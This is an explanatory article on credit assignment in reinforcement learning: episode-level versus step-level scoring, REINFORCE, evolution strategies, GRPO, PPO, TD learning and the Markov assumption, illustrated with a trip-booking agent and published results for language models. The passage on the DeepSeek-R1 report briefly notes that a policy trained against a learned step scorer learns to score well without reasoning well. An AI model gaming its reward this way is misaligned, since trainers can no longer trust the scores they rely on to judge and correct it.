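# Episode-level versus step-level credit assignment in training learned agents

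## Agents, episodes, steps and credit

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent's actions change its environment, and from time to time it receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward on later attempts. Engineers have trained robots and game-playing programs this way for decades. In the 2020s, developers began applying reinforcement learning to large language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

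In most such tasks the reward comes late and carries little information about which decisions earned it. Working out how much each decision contributed is called the credit assignment problem, and it goes back to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects six recent restatements of Minsky's question and concludes that researchers agree on it informally but have no settled mathematical definition of credit. Some training methods give the whole attempt a single score and make high-scoring attempts more likely. Others estimate the worth of each decision separately, which uses more of the information in an attempt but usually requires an assumption about what the agent can see.

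### A failed booking

Suppose an agent has to book a two-night trip in ten steps. It reads the request and searches for flights. At step 3 it chooses a cheap overnight flight that leaves on the 14th and lands on the 15th. It pays, opens a hotel site and filters the results by price. At step 7 it reserves a non-refundable room starting on the 14th. Then it fills in the guest's details, writes an itinerary and sends it. Because the traveller doesn't arrive on the first night, the hotel gives the room away, and the run scores 0 instead of the 1 it would have scored for a good trip.

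Step 7 is the most obvious cause of the failure, since its date is wrong. Step 3 also contributed, because the same date would have been right after a daytime flight. The other eight steps were fine, but a trainer who has only the score of 0 cannot distinguish them from steps 3 and 7.

### Definitions

The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ implements the policy. An *episode* (or trajectory) is one complete run, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots)$, where $r_t$ is the reward after the action at time $t$.

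A *step* is one decision within the episode. For a robot, it is a motor command. For a language model, it may be a token or a turn, which is one full response, often with a call to an outside tool. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, uses both units. It reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on a competition mathematics exam. In one reported setup on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The trip has ten steps if a step is a turn, and probably thousands if a step is a token.

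The *return* from step $t$ adds up the rewards from there until the run finishes at step $T$:

$$Z_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\,T-t} r_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The goal of training is a policy with the highest expected return from the start, $\mathbb{E}[Z_0]$. In the booking task the only reward arrives at the end, so with $\gamma = 1$ the return is 0 from every step of the failed run, and the return alone cannot distinguish step 7 from step 2.

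A *value function* is a prediction of the return to come. There are two common versions, one for states and one for actions in states:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[Z_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Z_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

Both values depend on the policy $\pi$ that finishes the run. A learned value function that guides a policy's training is also called a *critic*. The *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation.

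Some invented odds make this concrete. Suppose the policy picks the overnight flight half the time. After a daytime flight, 90% of runs succeed. After an overnight flight the policy gets the hotel date right two times in three; with the right date 90% of runs succeed, and with the wrong one none do. Then:

- Just before step 7, with the overnight flight booked, the value is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.9 = 0.6$. The wrong date has an advantage of $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$.
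- Just before step 3 the value is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.75. The overnight flight has an advantage of $0.6 - 0.75 = -0.15$.
- If nothing else in the run shifted the odds, every other step has an advantage of zero.

So step 7 accounts for most of the loss and step 3 for the rest. The two numbers add up to −0.75, which is the run's actual score minus the score expected at the start. An episode-level method would assign −0.75 to each of the ten steps, including the eight that did no harm.

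Step 3 receives blame only because this policy does not always copy the landing date into the hotel form later on. A policy that always did would succeed 90% of the time after either flight, so choosing the overnight one would not lower its success rate. A step's credit therefore depends on the policy and on the alternative action used for comparison. Zhang makes the same point in causal terms, arguing that a different reference action, or a different policy for the rest of the run, defines a different quantity, so a step's credit is defined only when both are specified.

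The last definition is the *Markov assumption*, that the current state contains everything from the past that bears on the future:

$$P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_0, A_0, \dots, S_t, A_t)$$

This condition concerns how the designer describes the state more than it concerns the world. A state value gives the same number to every run that passes through $s$. That is harmless if $s$ includes the flight's landing date. If $s$ is only the hotel page on the screen, runs with daytime and overnight flights share one estimate, and the estimate for "reserve from the 14th" averages a case where it is right with a case where it ruins the trip.

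### What is scored, what varies, and what is predicted

The labels "episode-based" and "step-based" each cover three separate design choices, although researchers often use them as if one label settled a method's design. Robotics researchers distinguished at least two of these choices.

In *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics*, Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters (2013) distinguish policy search methods by what they evaluate. Policy search here means looking for good policy parameters directly, typically without a value function. Episode-based evaluation produces a data set of pairs $(\theta, R)$, where $\theta$ is the parameters that controlled the robot and $R$ is the total reward of the run. Step-based evaluation produces triples $(x_t, u_t, Q_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the motor command, and $Q_t$ is an estimate of the reward still to come, often just the reward received in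 the rest of that run.

Each form can do something that the other cannot. When a robot learns to throw a ball at a target, a natural score is how close the ball ever came to it. That score is not a sum of rewards for separate moments, so an episode-based method can use it and a step-based method in this sense cannot. On the other hand, the total reward of a long run contains the noise of every step. The reward to come leaves out whatever happened before the action, and so varies less. (This saving disappears when the only reward arrives at the end, as it does for the trip.)

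Training that scores only whole episodes can still correct individual decisions. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a five-by-five grid on which an agent moves right or down and collects the number in each square. One square holds −5, and the agent reaches it by moving down from the square above. Q-learning, which learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each move, lowers its estimate for that move. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies and breeds from the best, never scores the move itself, but policies that make it get lower totals and leave fewer offspring, so the move becomes rare. Moriarty and colleagues call this implicit credit assignment, as opposed to the explicit credit assignment of Q-learning.

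An agent needs to vary its behaviour to have anything to compare, so the next choice is where to add the variation. Noise can be added to the actions, $u_t = \mu(x_t, t) + \varepsilon_t$, with a fresh draw at every step. It can also be added to the parameters $\theta$, often once at the start of the episode, after which the perturbed policy runs without further noise. Deisenroth and colleagues see much in favour of parameter noise for real robots. Fresh noise at every step makes the motor commands jump, which can damage the machine, and it can produce movements that the noise-free controller could never repeat. In their experience, however, action noise also smooths the expected return, and the search sometimes gets stuck less easily.

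Methods that perturb a policy's parameters usually score whole episodes, but two robot-learning algorithms, PoWER and PI², evaluate single steps. *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* (Sigaud and Stulp, 2018) cites newer methods that do the same with deep neural networks, using a critic to evaluate individual actions.

That leaves the question of whether value predictions learn from other predictions, which is called *bootstrapping*. A method without it waits for the end of the run and uses the actual return (a Monte Carlo estimate). A bootstrapping method corrects each prediction by means of the next one:

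$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the prediction is 5 in one state and 2 in the next, with no reward in between, the 5 comes down before anyone knows how the run ends.

Sigaud and Stulp divide step-based methods by how they estimate values. Methods with a "transient" critic make new Monte Carlo estimates from complete runs after each policy change, then discard them. Methods with a "persistent" critic keep one critic and update it throughout training by bootstrapping. The variance of Monte Carlo estimates grows with episode length. Bootstrapped estimates vary less, but they inherit the errors of the predictions they learn from, and training can settle on a poor policy or diverge. A compromise is to count $N$ steps of real reward before relying on a prediction.

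The table places five common methods on these axes. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, makes each action of a run more or less likely in proportion to the return. GRPO, a descendant used on language models, gives every token the run's score minus the average score of several runs on the same task. Actor-critic methods train a policy and a critic together.

| Method | What gets the score | Where variation enters | Bootstrapping |
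|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Whole episode, credited to the policy | Parameters | No |
| REINFORCE | Whole episode, copied to every action; a common variant uses the reward to come | Actions | No |
| GRPO | Whole episode relative to its group, copied to every token | Actions (sampled tokens) | No |
| Actor-critic | Each step, through the critic | Usually actions, sometimes parameters | Usually |
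| Q-learning | Each action in each state | Actions | Yes |

Sources disagree on how to classify REINFORCE. Deisenroth and colleagues list it as step-based, even when it uses the return of the whole episode, because its data consist of states and actions. Sigaud and Stulp also consider it step-based and place it among the transient critics. Zhang counts it as episode-level because every action gets the same return. For credit assignment, the useful test is whether any step can get a different score from its neighbours. By that test, REINFORCE with the full return and GRPO both give episode-level credit.

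Deisenroth and colleagues found no clear answer in 2013 about whether episode-level or step-level methods work better, and thought it depended on the problem. Five years later Sigaud and Stulp leaned towards step-level methods because, with large neural networks, methods with a persistent critic generally needed fewer runs, although evolutionary methods remained competitive in final performance given enough computing power to run many copies in parallel. Both surveys cover robots and continuous control but not language models, where a single episode may contain a hundred thousand tokens.

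### Three meanings of "unobservable steps"

People who argue for episode scores often do so because the steps are "unobservable". The word covers three situations that need different remedies.

Sometimes an agent cannot see the full state of its environment. A booking agent, for example, may not know how many rooms a hotel has left, and the last one may go while it compares prices. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the true state but does not reveal all of it. As Pignatelli and colleagues explain, the sequence of observations is then no longer Markovian, so the policy has to choose actions based on the history of the run so far. The remedy is memory or better sensors.

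In other cases, nobody supplies a reward for the intermediate steps. A chess program that learns only from wins and losses can observe the whole board at every move, and a complete record of the game exists, but the individual moves have no scores. A critic or a human grader might provide them.

The remaining sense concerns what people outside the agent can observe. A trainer or auditor may have the finished itinerary but no record of the searches, or may have the text but no access to the agent's internal state, meaning its memory and unspoken computation. Even a full transcript can omit information the agent had at the time. Zhang notes that feeding the text of a run back into a model is not the same as resuming from the exact state it was in, with its cached computations and random-number generator, and that neither operation restores the outside website. Better logs and saved checkpoints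 help trainers and auditors, but they don't help an agent that cannot see the room count.

Memory and credit assignment are easy to confuse, but *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) separates them. The agent uses memory when it needs a landing date at step 7 that it saw at step 3. Credit assignment is the trainer's problem of connecting the choice at step 7 with a score that arrives after step 10, and it remains even if the agent has perfect recall.

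Current research on language models gives these gaps unequal attention. Of the 42 credit assignment papers Zhang examined in full, 32 proposed a mechanism for steps whose correctness nobody can check directly, and 10 proposed one for partial observability. The papers were not a random sample, so these figures do not measure how common either problem is in practice.

Those who favour scoring whole episodes argue that the final result is what the trainer cares about, and that measuring it requires no assumption about what the agent can see. Those who favour scoring steps argue that a run contains far more information than its total score, and that a learner that ignores this information will need many more runs. A third position keeps the episode's result as the standard and uses step estimates to divide credit for it among the steps. Advocates of these positions disagree about whether step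 estimates can be trusted when part of the environment's state is hidden, how much an agent can learn from one number per episode, what an auditor can establish about training and behaviour when the steps cannot be seen, and how far a trainer can shape behaviour with each kind of score.

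## The case for scoring the whole episode

Supporters of episode-level credit point out that a trainer can tell which of two policies is better without knowing why. If one policy books nine trips in ten correctly and another books six, the first is better even if nobody can explain the failures. Evolutionary algorithms rely on this kind of comparison.

### Selecting whole policies

The simplest evolutionary algorithm in Moriarty and colleagues' survey works on the five-by-five grid described earlier. Each policy is a list of 25 moves, one for each square, and its fitness is the total reward it collects in one run, or the average over several runs if outcomes are partly random. Policies reproduce in proportion to their fitness, so one with twice the average fitness leaves about two offspring. The algorithm then swaps some moves between offspring and changes a few at random.

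A sample population of five policies shows how a single move receives credit. Two of them go right from the starting square and score 17 and 16. The other three go down and score 8, 9 and 11, so selection favours going right.

Going right is the better move, but its advantage looks much larger in this population than it really is. The policies that go right average 16.5, against 9.3 for those that go down. With perfect play afterwards, the two moves are worth 17 and 16. Most of the gap comes from what these policies happen to do later in the run, but the first move gets credit for it. Five policies are far too few for accurate estimates. A more typical population of 100 to 1,000 would combine each first move with a wider mix of later moves, so more of this error should average out.

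The algorithm also forgets what it has rejected. All five policies go right from the square above the −5, so the population holds no information about going down from there. Rarely visited squares cause a worse problem, because mutations there hardly affect fitness and the population can lose a correct move it had already found. A Q-learning table keeps estimates for good and bad moves alike. Evolution may also need hundreds of generations with hundreds or thousands of policies in each, and some of those policies will be very bad, so Moriarty and colleagues recommend training in simulation. (They recommend the same for Q-learning.)

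Evolution can work with an incomplete description of the state. The proof that Q-learning converges to the best policy assumes that nothing is hidden from the agent and that it visits every state infinitely often. Realistic tasks satisfy neither condition. In a small task where two different states look identical to the agent, evolution found the best available policy and Q-learning did not. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2014 survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* makes the general claim that direct search needs neither value functions nor Markov assumptions.

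This is easy to see for evolutionary methods, because the fitness calculation doesn't use states. It is less obvious for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action in each situation.

### Why the environment drops out of the gradient

The derivation of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, begins with the probability of a whole episode. Let $e_0$ be what the agent sees first, and let $e_{t+1}$ be whatever the environment returns after action $a_t$, including any reward. Let $h_t = (e_0, a_0, e_1, a_1, \dots, e_t)$ be the full history up to the moment when the agent chooses $a_t$. Then

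$$p_\theta(\tau) = P(e_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t, \theta)\; P(e_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The environment's response may depend on everything that has happened so far, so this formula makes no Markov assumption. The policy may use the whole history or only the latest observation. In the booking task, the $P$ factors include the unknown probability that another customer takes the last room while the agent compares prices.

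Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log P(e_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, \theta) + \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log P(e_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the middle sum. Changing the agent's network makes some histories more common than others, but it doesn't change how the hotel site responds to a given history and action. When we differentiate with respect to $\theta$, the environment's terms are constants and vanish:

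$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, \theta)$$

Training tries to raise the expected score $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $R(\tau)$ is the score of the episode. Since $\nabla p = p \,\nabla \log p$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, \theta) \right]$$

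To estimate this, the trainer runs the agent, records its actions, computes the parameter change that would make each action more likely, and multiplies that change by the episode's score. The trainer needs no model of the hotel site and no value function. $R$ can be any function of the whole episode, as in the ball-throwing example.

The odds from the booking example show how one score for the whole run still reaches the right step. The policy picks the overnight flight half the time, and runs then succeed 60% of the time, against 90% after a daytime flight. Suppose a single parameter controls this choice, and raising it makes the overnight flight more likely. With a standard (logistic) choice rule at even odds, $\nabla \log \pi$ is $+0.5$ when the policy picks the overnight flight and $-0.5$ when it picks the daytime one. The expected update is

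$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times 0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.075$$

The update is negative, so the overnight flight becomes less likely. The update equals the slope of the true success rate, and the trainer computes it without estimating the value of step 3. A single run can produce an update in the wrong direction, since a successful run with an overnight flight makes that flight more likely. The formula is correct on average, but individual estimates vary widely.

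Trainers usually subtract a constant baseline $b$ from the score, giving $R(\tau) - b$. This leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 and so the expected value of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ is zero. If $b$ is the average score, the update makes actions from above-average episodes more likely and actions from below-average episodes less likely.

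REINFORCE requires the policy to sample its actions at random. The trainer has to know the probability of each action given what the agent saw, and that probability has to be differentiable in $\theta$. Language models meet these conditions easily because they compute a probability for every token before sampling one, but controllers made of hand-written rules usually don't. The derivation shows how to improve a policy that acts on what the agent can see, so if the room count is hidden, even the best such policy may be poor.

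### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy (ES) does without action probabilities as well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to all the parameters of language models with billions of them. Each iteration of their algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ random seeds. Each seed generates a noise vector $\varepsilon_n$ with one normally distributed number for every parameter of the model.
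2. Make $N$ variants of the model with parameters $\theta + \sigma \varepsilon_n$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise.
3. Run each variant on the training problems and record one score, $R_n$.
4. Standardise the scores, $Z_n = (R_n - R_{\text{mean}})/R_{\text{std}}$.
5. Move the original parameters towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n \varepsilon_n$$

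If four variants score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the $Z_n$ are $+1, +1, -1, -1$. If the noise on one parameter was 0.5, 1.0, −0.3 and 0.8, the sum weighted by $Z_n$ is $0.5 + 1.0 + 0.3 - 0.8 = 1.0$, and that parameter moves by $0.25\alpha$. Every other parameter is updated the same way, with the same four scores but its own noise.

The ES update follows from the derivation above, except that the trainer samples parameters, whereas in REINFORCE the agent samples actions. The gradient of the log-probability of drawing $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon/\sigma$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ absorbs the $1/\sigma$. The terms for everything that happens during the run, including the agent's own choices, vanish for the same reason the environment's terms did before. ES therefore needs only the score from each run, and the policy could be a rule-based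 program, provided it has numerical parameters to perturb.

Because ES never computes gradients through the network, it also needs only about as much memory as running the model. A machine can regenerate any noise vector from its seed, so machines working in parallel exchange only seeds and scores.

### GRPO and the wasted step

Most language-model developers who score whole episodes use a policy gradient instead, usually GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For a group of $K$ runs, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, give the advantage of run $i$ as

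$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min\big(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-c, 1+c)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio more than $c$ away from 1, which limits how much a single lucky group can change the model. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a positive $\hat{A}_i$ pushes up the probability of every token in the response.

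Suppose four runs of the booking task score 1, 1, 0 and 0, as in the ES example, so the advantages are again $+1, +1, -1, -1$. In the first successful run, the agent takes an overnight flight, spends step 5 reading about airport parking that the traveller doesn't need, and at step 7 reserves the room from the correct date. GRPO gives both steps $+1$, although step 7 was crucial and step 5 was useless. In a failed run, the agent searches for flights sensibly but then enters the wrong hotel date, and both steps get $-1$.

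Over many groups these errors tend to cancel. If the agent reads about parking equally often in good and bad runs, that step gets as many $+1$s as $-1$s, and its probability drifts without a consistent direction. The correct hotel date turns up mostly in good runs, so its probability rises. But an outcome reward alone doesn't discourage harmless wasted steps like reading about parking, so they can persist indefinitely unless the score also penalizes time or length.

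Developers accepted this partly because the step-level alternative needs more memory. The usual step-level method for language models has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method whose critic is typically another network about as large as the model in training. GRPO replaces the critic with the group's average. *ESSAM* (Sun, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, PPO needed on average 18 times as much memory as ES, and GRPO 10 times as much. For an 8-billion-parameter model, PPO took 314 GiB.

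The 2025 DeepSeek-R1 report explains why the model was trained without a process reward model, a network that scores intermediate reasoning steps. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. And once a learned model assigns the step rewards, the policy finds ways to score well without reasoning well, so the developers would have to keep retraining the scorer. The report describes such models as useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but concludes that the benefit is too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

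These reasons are strongest where the outcome is easy to check, as it is for a maths problem with a known answer. They have little bearing on tasks where the final result is hard to judge. They are also practical objections to step-level scoring, so better step labels could weaken them.

### How ES compares with GRPO

In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, Qiu and colleagues reported that ES far outperformed PPO and GRPO. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. ES used a population of only 30, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters or fewer. For PPO and GRPO, they tried a grid of settings and kept the best, and they ran GRPO with group sizes of 8 and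 30. On Qwen-2.5-3B, ES reached 60.5% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for the best GRPO run and 20.1% for PPO.

The revised version of February 2026 adds baselines from VERL, a widely used training library, at its default settings for maths. On the same model, GRPO now reaches 37.8%, and Dr.GRPO, a variant that among other changes stops normalising by response length, reaches 43.8%. ES still leads with 60.5%, but the new baselines cut its lead from 28 points to about 17. On five maths benchmarks, Qiu and colleagues claim only that ES is competitive with the best published reinforcement-learning models, which other teams had tuned extensively. They also report that GRPO's reward varied about 15 times as much as that of ES over four runs of a task that rewarded short answers.

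Other groups did not reproduce ES's large lead. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared Qiu and colleagues' ES code with VERL's GRPO on two small models and four tasks, using 200 training examples per task. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO. That is true of every comparison except Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, where ES trails by more than 22 points. They suggest that differences in GRPO implementations, settings or evaluation may explain the conflict with the earlier result.

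Hoy and colleagues tuned both ES and GRPO on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and found ES slightly ahead on all four of their tasks after 300 iterations. After 100 iterations, ES led on three tasks but trailed on chemistry questions, scoring 68.1% against GRPO's 74.9%. Sun and colleagues objected that Qiu and colleagues had trained on a fixed set of 200 examples. They used a more standard procedure on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found that plain ES scored below GRPO on all seven models.

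| Comparison | Model and task | ES (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, first version | Qwen-2.5-3B, Countdown | 60.5 | 32.5 |
| Qiu and colleagues, revised | Qwen-2.5-3B, Countdown | 60.5 | 43.8 (Dr.GRPO) |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues, 300 iterations | Qwen3-4B, Countdown | 78.6 | 74.5 |
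| Sun and colleagues | Average of seven models, GSM8K | 75.97 | 78.34 |

So ES can train language models to roughly GRPO's accuracy, and which method does better depends on the model, the task and the quality of the GRPO implementation. Sun and colleagues closed nearly all of the remaining gap on GSM8K with a modified ES. It first shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the score, estimates the update there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours regions where small changes to the parameters don't lower the score much. The modified version averaged 78.27%, but on most models it took longer to train than GRPO, up to 3.3 times as long.

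### What the model forgets

Accuracy on the trained task doesn't show what happens to the model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, separately with evolution strategies (ES) and GRPO, and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The experiment covered only one model and one measure of existing abilities, so it suggests a risk but doesn't establish a general result.

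How much ES harms a model's existing abilities depends heavily on the number of iterations and varies by ability. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence, using 100 ES iterations for each because 300 caused a marked loss on the earlier tasks. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

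Both groups found that ES moves the parameters much further than GRPO does. In Hoy and colleagues' runs the total change was about 90 to 107 times as large, and they have a convincing explanation for most of it. Most directions in a space of four billion parameters have almost no effect on the task. Along those directions the scores are unrelated to the noise, so each update is a small random step, and random steps add up. If $d$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of iterations, the expected squared distance is

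$$\|\Delta\theta\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}$$

With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$) and four billion parameters, this gives a distance of about 87 after 100 iterations and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00. So almost all of the movement under ES is what pure drift would produce, and the part that improves task performance is small by comparison.

Drift also helps explain a disagreement about side effects. Qiu and colleagues found that ES changed the model's outputs less than GRPO did, but they measured this on the training task. Hoy and colleagues found the same on the first task in their sequence, but on other tasks ES changed the outputs more. Training on maths shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO (a nat is a unit of difference between probability distributions). Averaged over three repetitions,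 ES had more than twice GRPO's ratio of off-task to on-task change, though the repetitions differed widely.

Evolution strategies (ES) and GRPO both use episode scores, so the difference between them doesn't count against those scores. ES uses 30 scores to estimate which of its perturbations mattered, whereas GRPO also uses the gradient of the token probabilities, which identifies the parameters that produced the tokens.

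Comparing GRPO with PPO is a better test of episode scores, since PPO has a critic. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GRPO beat PPO on six of seven models, averaging 78.34% to PPO's 77.72%, so the critic brought no visible benefit on short maths problems. But these problems have no hidden state and no website that changes while the agent works. According to the derivation above, episode scores have their clearest advantage in tasks that do have these features, but those tasks also involve long runs, which make a single score hardest to learn from.

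## The case for scoring each step

Supporters of step-level credit object that an episode-level trainer records ten steps of the failed booking but scores them all with one number. They want to score each decision on its own effect, so that training makes the wrong hotel date less likely and leaves the eight harmless steps alone. They also want the trainer to reuse experience across runs. If a thousand earlier runs reached the hotel form with an overnight flight booked, the trainer can estimate the value of that position from their outcomes and use the estimate in every later run that gets there.

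In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated a language model's chance of a correct answer before and after each step of its maths solutions. Most steps barely changed that chance, so a method that gives every token the same score rewards or punishes many tokens that made little difference.

### Passing a reward backwards

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the bootstrapping rule given earlier. After each step it moves the value of the state the agent has just left by $\alpha$ times the TD error, which compares the old prediction with the reward just received plus the new prediction:

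$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose every run passes through four states, A, B, C and D, and then ends with a reward of 1. All values start at 0, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The values after each run are:

| After run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
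| 10 | 0.828 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

In the first run only D changes, because the other three states lead to states whose value is still 0. In the second run C moves halfway towards D's 0.5. A's value doesn't change until the fourth run. A Monte Carlo learner with the same $\alpha$ would raise all four values to 0.5 after one run, so bootstrapping is slower on this chain.

Bootstrapping helps when different routes lead to the same state. Suppose state D now leads to success nine times in ten, and the learner has seen it a thousand times. A run reaches D from a new state, E, and fails. A Monte Carlo learner's only evidence about E is that return of 0. TD learning instead moves its estimate for E towards 0.9, the value of D learned from a thousand earlier runs that never visited E.

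### Q-learning

The TD rule above estimates how well the current policy will do. Q-learning estimates how well the agent could do if it chose the best action from the next state onwards:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

The maximum in Q-learning changes which step gets the blame for the failed trip. The overnight flight is worth 0.6 under the booking policy, but Q-learning values it using the better of the two hotel dates, which is worth 0.9. This gives the overnight flight the same value as the daytime one, so step 7 gets all the blame and step 3 gets none.

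Q-learning can also learn from runs by older or worse policies, because its target doesn't depend on what the agent did next. But taking the maximum tends to select actions whose estimated values are too high by chance, and bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. The maximum is also much harder to compute when the action is a paragraph of text than when it is one of six buttons in a game.

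### Actor-critic methods and the parameter λ

Actor-critic methods keep the policy gradient from the previous section but replace the episode's score with an estimate of each action's advantage. If the critic is accurate, the average TD error after an action equals that action's advantage. When the agent enters the wrong hotel date, the critic's value estimate drops from 0.6 to 0, giving a TD error of −0.6 before the run finishes.

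Most current methods use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) introduced. It adds up the TD errors from the current step onwards, with weights that shrink at a rate set by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$ only the next prediction counts. With $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$.

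Consider an unlucky run of the booking task. The agent takes the overnight flight and enters the correct hotel date, which raises the value from 0.6 to 0.9, but the trip fails at step 10 for an unrelated reason. The TD error is $+0.3$ at step 7 and $-0.9$ at step 10, three steps later. With $\gamma = 1$, step 7 gets a credit of $0.3 - 0.9\lambda^3$:

- With $\lambda = 0$ the credit is $+0.3$, which is the true advantage.
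- With $\lambda = 0.5$ it is about $+0.19$.
- With $\lambda = 1$ it is $-0.6$, so the update discourages the correct date. Nine runs in ten go well and give $+0.4$, so the average over many runs is still $+0.3$.

Now suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.5 after the correct date. With $\lambda = 0$, step 7 gets $-0.1$ in every run, and collecting more runs doesn't help unless the critic improves. With $\lambda = 1$, that prediction cancels out and the average is still right. So a low $\lambda$ reduces the effect of luck and increases the effect of the critic's errors.

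A common starting value for $\lambda$ is 0.95, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the simulated control tasks of *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), setting $\lambda$ to 0.97, which introduces a little bias, gave fast early progress, but values closer to 1 gave better final performance.

### Where the Markov assumption enters

Bootstrapping needs the Markov assumption because it replaces everything that might happen next with one number, $V(s_{t+1})$. In the example with state E, 0.9 is the right target only if runs that reach D from E do as well afterward as earlier runs through D did. If E leads to an overnight flight and the description of D omits the landing date, the target is wrong.

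A value function also assigns equal states the same value, so even a Monte Carlo critic, which doesn't bootstrap, has the problem described earlier with look-alike hotel pages.

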